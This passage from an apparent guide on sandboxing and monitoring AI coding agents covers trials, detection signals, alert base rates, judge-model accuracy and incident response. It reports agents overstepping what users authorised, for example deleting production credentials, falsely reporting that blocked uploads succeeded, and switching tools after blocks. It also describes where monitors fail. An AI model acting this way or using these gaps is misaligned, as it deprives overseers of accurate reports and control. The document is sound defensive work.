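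Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured both harm and lost work, though only with one small local model on tasks they wrote themselves. A restrictive sandbox stopped all the harm they could observe. Like ShellPlan, it also prevented some legitimate work. Every harmless task that needed the network failed, while harmless local tasks still succeeded. When a program outside the sandbox forwarded approved requests, legitimate uploads worked again, but some secrets also leaked.

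### What to measure locally

A team's own figures will be more useful than any benchmark's, because how much the limits hinder an agent depends heavily on what the team's projects need. Bugs the team has already fixed make good test tasks, since they have known solutions.

1. Apply the known fix and run the build and tests inside the sandbox, without an agent. This costs nothing in model fees. If something fails, the team can prepare a dependency in advance, change the limit, or give that kind of work to a person.
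2. Run the agent on the same tasks with and without the limits, using the same model, harness and time allowance. The unrestricted runs should take place in a disposable machine without credentials.
3. If the loss is large, restore one permission at a time to find the cause. *Aletheia* (2026) does the reverse, removing single permissions that a project has requested to see whether the agent can still finish the task.

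For each policy, the team should record the share of tasks solved, the cost per solved task, the time taken, timeouts, and the operations the sandbox blocked. It should also record the time developers spend on approvals and on finishing failed tasks, which can easily cost more than the model. With 30 tasks and three attempts at each, a difference of up to about 13 percentage points between two policies could be chance if the agent normally solves 70% of the tasks. A trial this small will therefore show whether a policy makes the agent useless, but not whether it makes the agent slightly worse.

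The team should test protection in the same trial. It can put a harmless marker where a secret would normally be, then check whether the marker reaches a test server the team controls and whether any protected file has changed. The agent's own report isn't enough, because in one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a filter blocked four uploads and the agent reported each time that it had published the file.

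## Monitoring when harmful commands look like development

Tests before launch cannot cover everything an agent will do over months of work, so someone also has to monitor its sessions. The closest published guide is DET0172, MITRE's *Behavior-chain, platform-aware detection strategy for T1127 Trusted Developer Utilities Proxy Execution (Windows)* (2025), but most of its signals also match a coding agent's normal work, as the first section noted.

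### Which of MITRE's signals still help

DET0172 calls for an alert when the first signal below occurs together with any of the others. It uses Windows logs of process starts, library loads, new files and network connections, and gives 30 minutes as an example of the maximum time between related events. The last column is an inference from how coding agents work, not part of MITRE's strategy.

| Signal | In a coding agent's normal work | What still deserves an alert |
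|---|---|---|
| The utility runs in a non-developer context | Never, on a developer's machine | A coding agent on a machine where nobody writes software |
| It starts a shell or another suspicious program | Constant | A program this project has never needed, such as one that manages accounts |
| It loads an unsigned library | Common, because a library the project has just built is unsigned | A library from outside the project and its package folders |
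| It writes a new program and runs it | Every compile-and-test cycle | A new program outside the build folder, or one still running after the session |
| It connects to the network at once | Most package installations | An unapproved destination, or any connection during offline work |

MITRE expects organisations to adjust the strategy. They can list the machines where developers work and the parent processes, such as build systems, that often run these utilities legitimately. Adding the coding agent to the list of parents would silence the alerts, but it would also hide the activity of any malicious package the agent installs, because that package runs under the agent too. It is safer to suppress an alert only when the program, the folder and the destination are all expected.

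Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* gives some evidence about which rules remain useful. It covers one week of June 2026 on Windows machines that run the security company's software. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocks on agents' activity came from rules against credential theft and 28.8% from rules about running code. The credential rule triggered most often stops programs from decrypting logins saved in a browser. A popular add-on that lets agents operate a browser decrypts these logins. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks blocking it was right.

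Sophos has narrowed another rule, which it wrote more than five years ago to detect an odd way of formatting PowerShell commands that attackers used as a mild disguise. Agents now format commands in similar ways. It is sensible to treat this rule differently from the one for saved passwords, because a command's appearance is weak evidence of an agent's purpose, but access to saved passwords matters whoever wanted it.

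Switching tools after a block is also a much weaker sign of a human attacker than it used to be, because harmless agents now do it routinely. In one case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site with a Windows utility that attackers often use. Sophos blocked it, and about ten minutes later Codex tried a different utility, which Sophos also blocked. Writing to the folder of programs that start at login is still unusual. Sophos blocked Cursor from doing this once and couldn't determine why Cursor had tried.

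Ready-made rules may cover very little of this. Splunk's collection for T1127 has two searches, both for a single Microsoft compiler.

### Logs the agent can't alter

The 2024 guidance from CISA and its partners warns that a single indicator rarely reveals living off the land and that default logging seldom records enough. It recommends keeping detailed logs in a separate central store where nobody can change existing entries.

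For a coding agent, this means copying records off the machine while the session is running. Shell history is a poor record because an ordinary user can edit it. The operating system's audit log is better, provided the agent doesn't have administrator rights. The harness's transcript should go to the central store too. Transcripts can contain source code and passwords, so few people should be able to read them.

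CISA also recommends checking regularly that events reach the store and trigger alerts, since an update can break either step. A team could add this to its startup checks by attempting one forbidden but harmless operation and confirming that the alert arrives.

Some of the guidance needs adjusting for agents. It treats a text editor that starts network tools as suspicious, but an editor with a built-in agent may do this routinely. Activity at odd hours is a weak warning sign if developers leave agents running overnight. Blocked connections become more informative when the agent needs only two destinations. The number of different blocked destinations is a better measure than the number of attempts, which automatic retries inflate.

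### A baseline for each task and repository

CISA advises organisations to define the normal behaviour of automated tools, including when they run, which machines they contact and which accounts they affect. A network scanner does much the same thing every night, but a coding agent's behaviour depends on its assignment. A separate baseline for each kind of task in each repository would therefore make sense. This is an inference from CISA's advice, not a tested method. For the project that contains auth.ts, it might look like this:

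| Task | Expected changes | Expected destinations | Worth a look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain some code | None | Model service | Any change to a file |
| Fix a failing test | Source and test files | Model service | A new package, or a change to build files or agent settings |
| Update a dependency | Lockfile, package list, some source files | Model service, internal mirror | A newly approved install script, or another package source |

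The baseline lists effects instead of commands because different models run different commands for the same task, so a model upgrade could make a baseline of commands useless. After the upgrade, a given fix should still change the same few files.

The trial runs on old bugs can supply the first data for the baseline. Somebody should check those runs first, or a compromise during the trial will become part of the baseline. The task label should come from the developer or the issue tracker, because an agent that chose its own label could choose the one with the loosest limits.

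### Why most alerts will be false

Suppose a company's agents run 200,000 commands a day, of which 20 are harmful, and a detector catches 80% of the harmful ones. These numbers are invented. The detector then produces 16 real alerts a day, plus a number of false ones that depends on its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands it flags:

share of alerts that are real = 16 ÷ (16 + 199,980 × false-alarm rate)

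| | 1% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | About 2,000 | About 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.8% | 7% |
| Review time at two minutes an alert | 67 hours | 7 hours |
| Chance of a false alert in a session of 100 harmless commands | 63% | 10% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, the company would need eight or nine people to read alerts all day, and more than 99% of those alerts would be for harmless commands. At 0.1%, one person could read them all. A better catch rate would barely help, because even if a detector caught all 20 harmful commands, about 99% of its alerts would still be false at a 1% false-alarm rate.

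Whether to block automatically depends mostly on how much a false alarm disrupts the agent's work. If the agent can try another approach, a company might accept 200 unnecessary blocks a day. If each block ended the session, the 1% detector would cut most long sessions short. Blocking has one big advantage over review because it happens before the command runs.

Randomly sampling commands is a poor way to find harm, because a daily sample of 1,000 would include a harmful command only about one day in ten. Sampling the alerts is more useful, because reviewing 50 of them will usually show which rule produces the most false alarms. To measure the catch rate, the team can plant harmless test actions and count how many the detector flags.

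Examining fewer commands also helps. Suppose 1,000 of the 200,000 involve a credential, a protected file or an unfamiliar address, and these include half of the harmful ones. The 1% detector would then raise about 18 alerts a day, eight of them real, which a person can investigate properly. Another defence, mainly the sandbox, would have to stop the ten harmful commands outside this group.

Real alerts are similarly lopsided. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) sorts about 73,000 AI-related alerts from customers of the security company Intezer. Of these, 94.1% were noise, 5.8% were genuine risks, such as agents running with permission checks off, and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, were attacks. None of the confirmed attacks came through a company's own agent. The attacks Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies. These figures come from a company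 that sells automated alert handling, and an attack that looked enough like development could have been counted as noise.

The proportions change once analysts have filtered the alerts. Sophos reviewed 86 cases tagged for AI involvement from a year of investigations. It confirmed 34 as adversarial activity and found that 25 were harmless developer tools.

### What to watch

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
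|---|---|---|
| Command text | The requested program and action, before it runs | What a script or test does once it starts |
| Effects on files and network | What changed and where data went | Whether the user wanted it, and often the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Stated task | Actions that go beyond the request | Harm that the request itself includes |
| Visible reasoning | Why the agent chose an action, sometimes before it acts | Anything the model doesn't write down |

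A log of shell commands does not record everything an agent does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also recorded events from the harness, because its built-in tools for reading and editing files never go through the shell. They compared the files before and after each run as well.

One scenario shows why the stated task matters. A user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the four agents shown deleted the credentials. The deletion was an ordinary command with an ordinary effect, and it was harmful only because the user hadn't asked for it.

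In paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped what the user had authorised 17.1% of the time when the prompt didn't spell out the authorisation, and never when it did. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for benchmarks, since an agent can follow a stated authorisation without inferring any limits itself. Teams have good reason to write the limits down, and a monitor can then compare the agent's actions with them.

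Giving a monitor more information can make it worse. Anthropic shows the judge model in Claude Code's automatic mode only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's explanations and the tools' output made the judge worse at spotting overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the judge missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

A model's reasoning can still help a separate monitor, and OpenAI believes such a monitor would have given early warning of the Hugging Face intrusion. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Teams should therefore use reasoning to supplement records of files and network connections.

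Combining sources can reveal a real problem among many unhelpful alerts. Elastic, another security company, describes a developer's Mac that had produced many such alerts about agents and VPN programs. One investigation started from the reputation of a domain contacted by a process running under the agent, and another from a group of related alerts. Both led to the same sequence of events, in which credentials left the machine and a program was set to start automatically.

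### What the 83% figure covers

Anthropic reports that automatic mode catches about 83% of overeager actions before they run. The figure comes from 52 real actions, taken during its employees' sessions, that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

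In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls. In the invented company above, that would mean about 800 false blocks a day and 17 correct ones, so only 2% of blocks would be correct. This is tolerable because a false block usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present.

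The 83% doesn't measure protection against deliberate attacks, which Anthropic tested separately. In August, after outside testing by Apollo Research and some changes, Anthropic reported that the judge missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12%. The 83% also excludes edits inside the project, which skip the judge and can include changes to build files.

Results elsewhere have been much worse. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the judge missed as many as 81% of harmful actions and 36.8% of actions were outside its scope. The tests used different actions, so a company can't use either miss rate to predict its own.

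### Two blind spots

Running an agent in a virtual machine hides its activity from security software on the host, which detects the virtual machine as a single process but can't detect the programs or files inside it. Business customers raised this problem with Anthropic about Claude Cowork. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

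Fishbein nevertheless recommends isolation, partly because separating the agent's actions from the developer's makes monitoring easier. Isolation does make activity easier to attribute to the agent, but less of that activity is visible from the host. A team can install a sensor inside the virtual machine and also log connections at the proxy outside it. If hostile code gains full control of the virtual machine, it may be able to disable the sensor, but the proxy's log will survive.

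Monitoring can also miss a harmful request that the agent had permission to make. Anthropic warns that once hostile text has led an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. In the Claude Cowork case, the proxy would have recorded a connection to an approved domain, but not whether the account was the attacker's or the user's.

A search for errors and refusals will not find data sent out through a permitted command, because the request succeeds. The log should record which account received the data, how much the agent sent and which task it was working on. The agent should also have its own identity, so that its requests can be told apart from the developer's. Even then, someone has to compare successful requests with the task, and the data may already have been sent. Inspecting a tool's output before the model reads it and limiting where the agent can send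 data are therefore more useful here than a better log.

### Responding to a suspicious session

The responder should first stop the session and everything it started. Closing the harness may leave background programs running, so pausing the machine and cutting its network connection is safer. The company should decide in advance who can do this without asking for approval, because staff had a chance to stop the ExploitGym run in June and let it continue.

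Next, the responder should revoke every credential the session could reach, even if the logs don't show the agent using it. The responder has to isolate the machine first, because malware like the Tensorlake worm can react to a revoked token. Separate credentials for each session, as in Claude Cowork, make revoking them much easier.

Before anyone deletes a disposable machine, the responder should save a copy of its disk along with the transcript, the process records and the proxy's log. This material belongs somewhere agents don't read, in case it contains a hostile prompt.

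Finally, the responder has to look for anything the session left behind. Places to check include memory files, standing instructions, the saved state of scheduled agents, git hooks, editor tasks, agent settings, scheduled jobs and startup folders. The search should also cover branches the agent pushed, packages it published and any other machine that has copied the project since the session began. Rebuilding the agent's machine from a clean image and restoring only reviewed source files is usually safer than trying to clean it.
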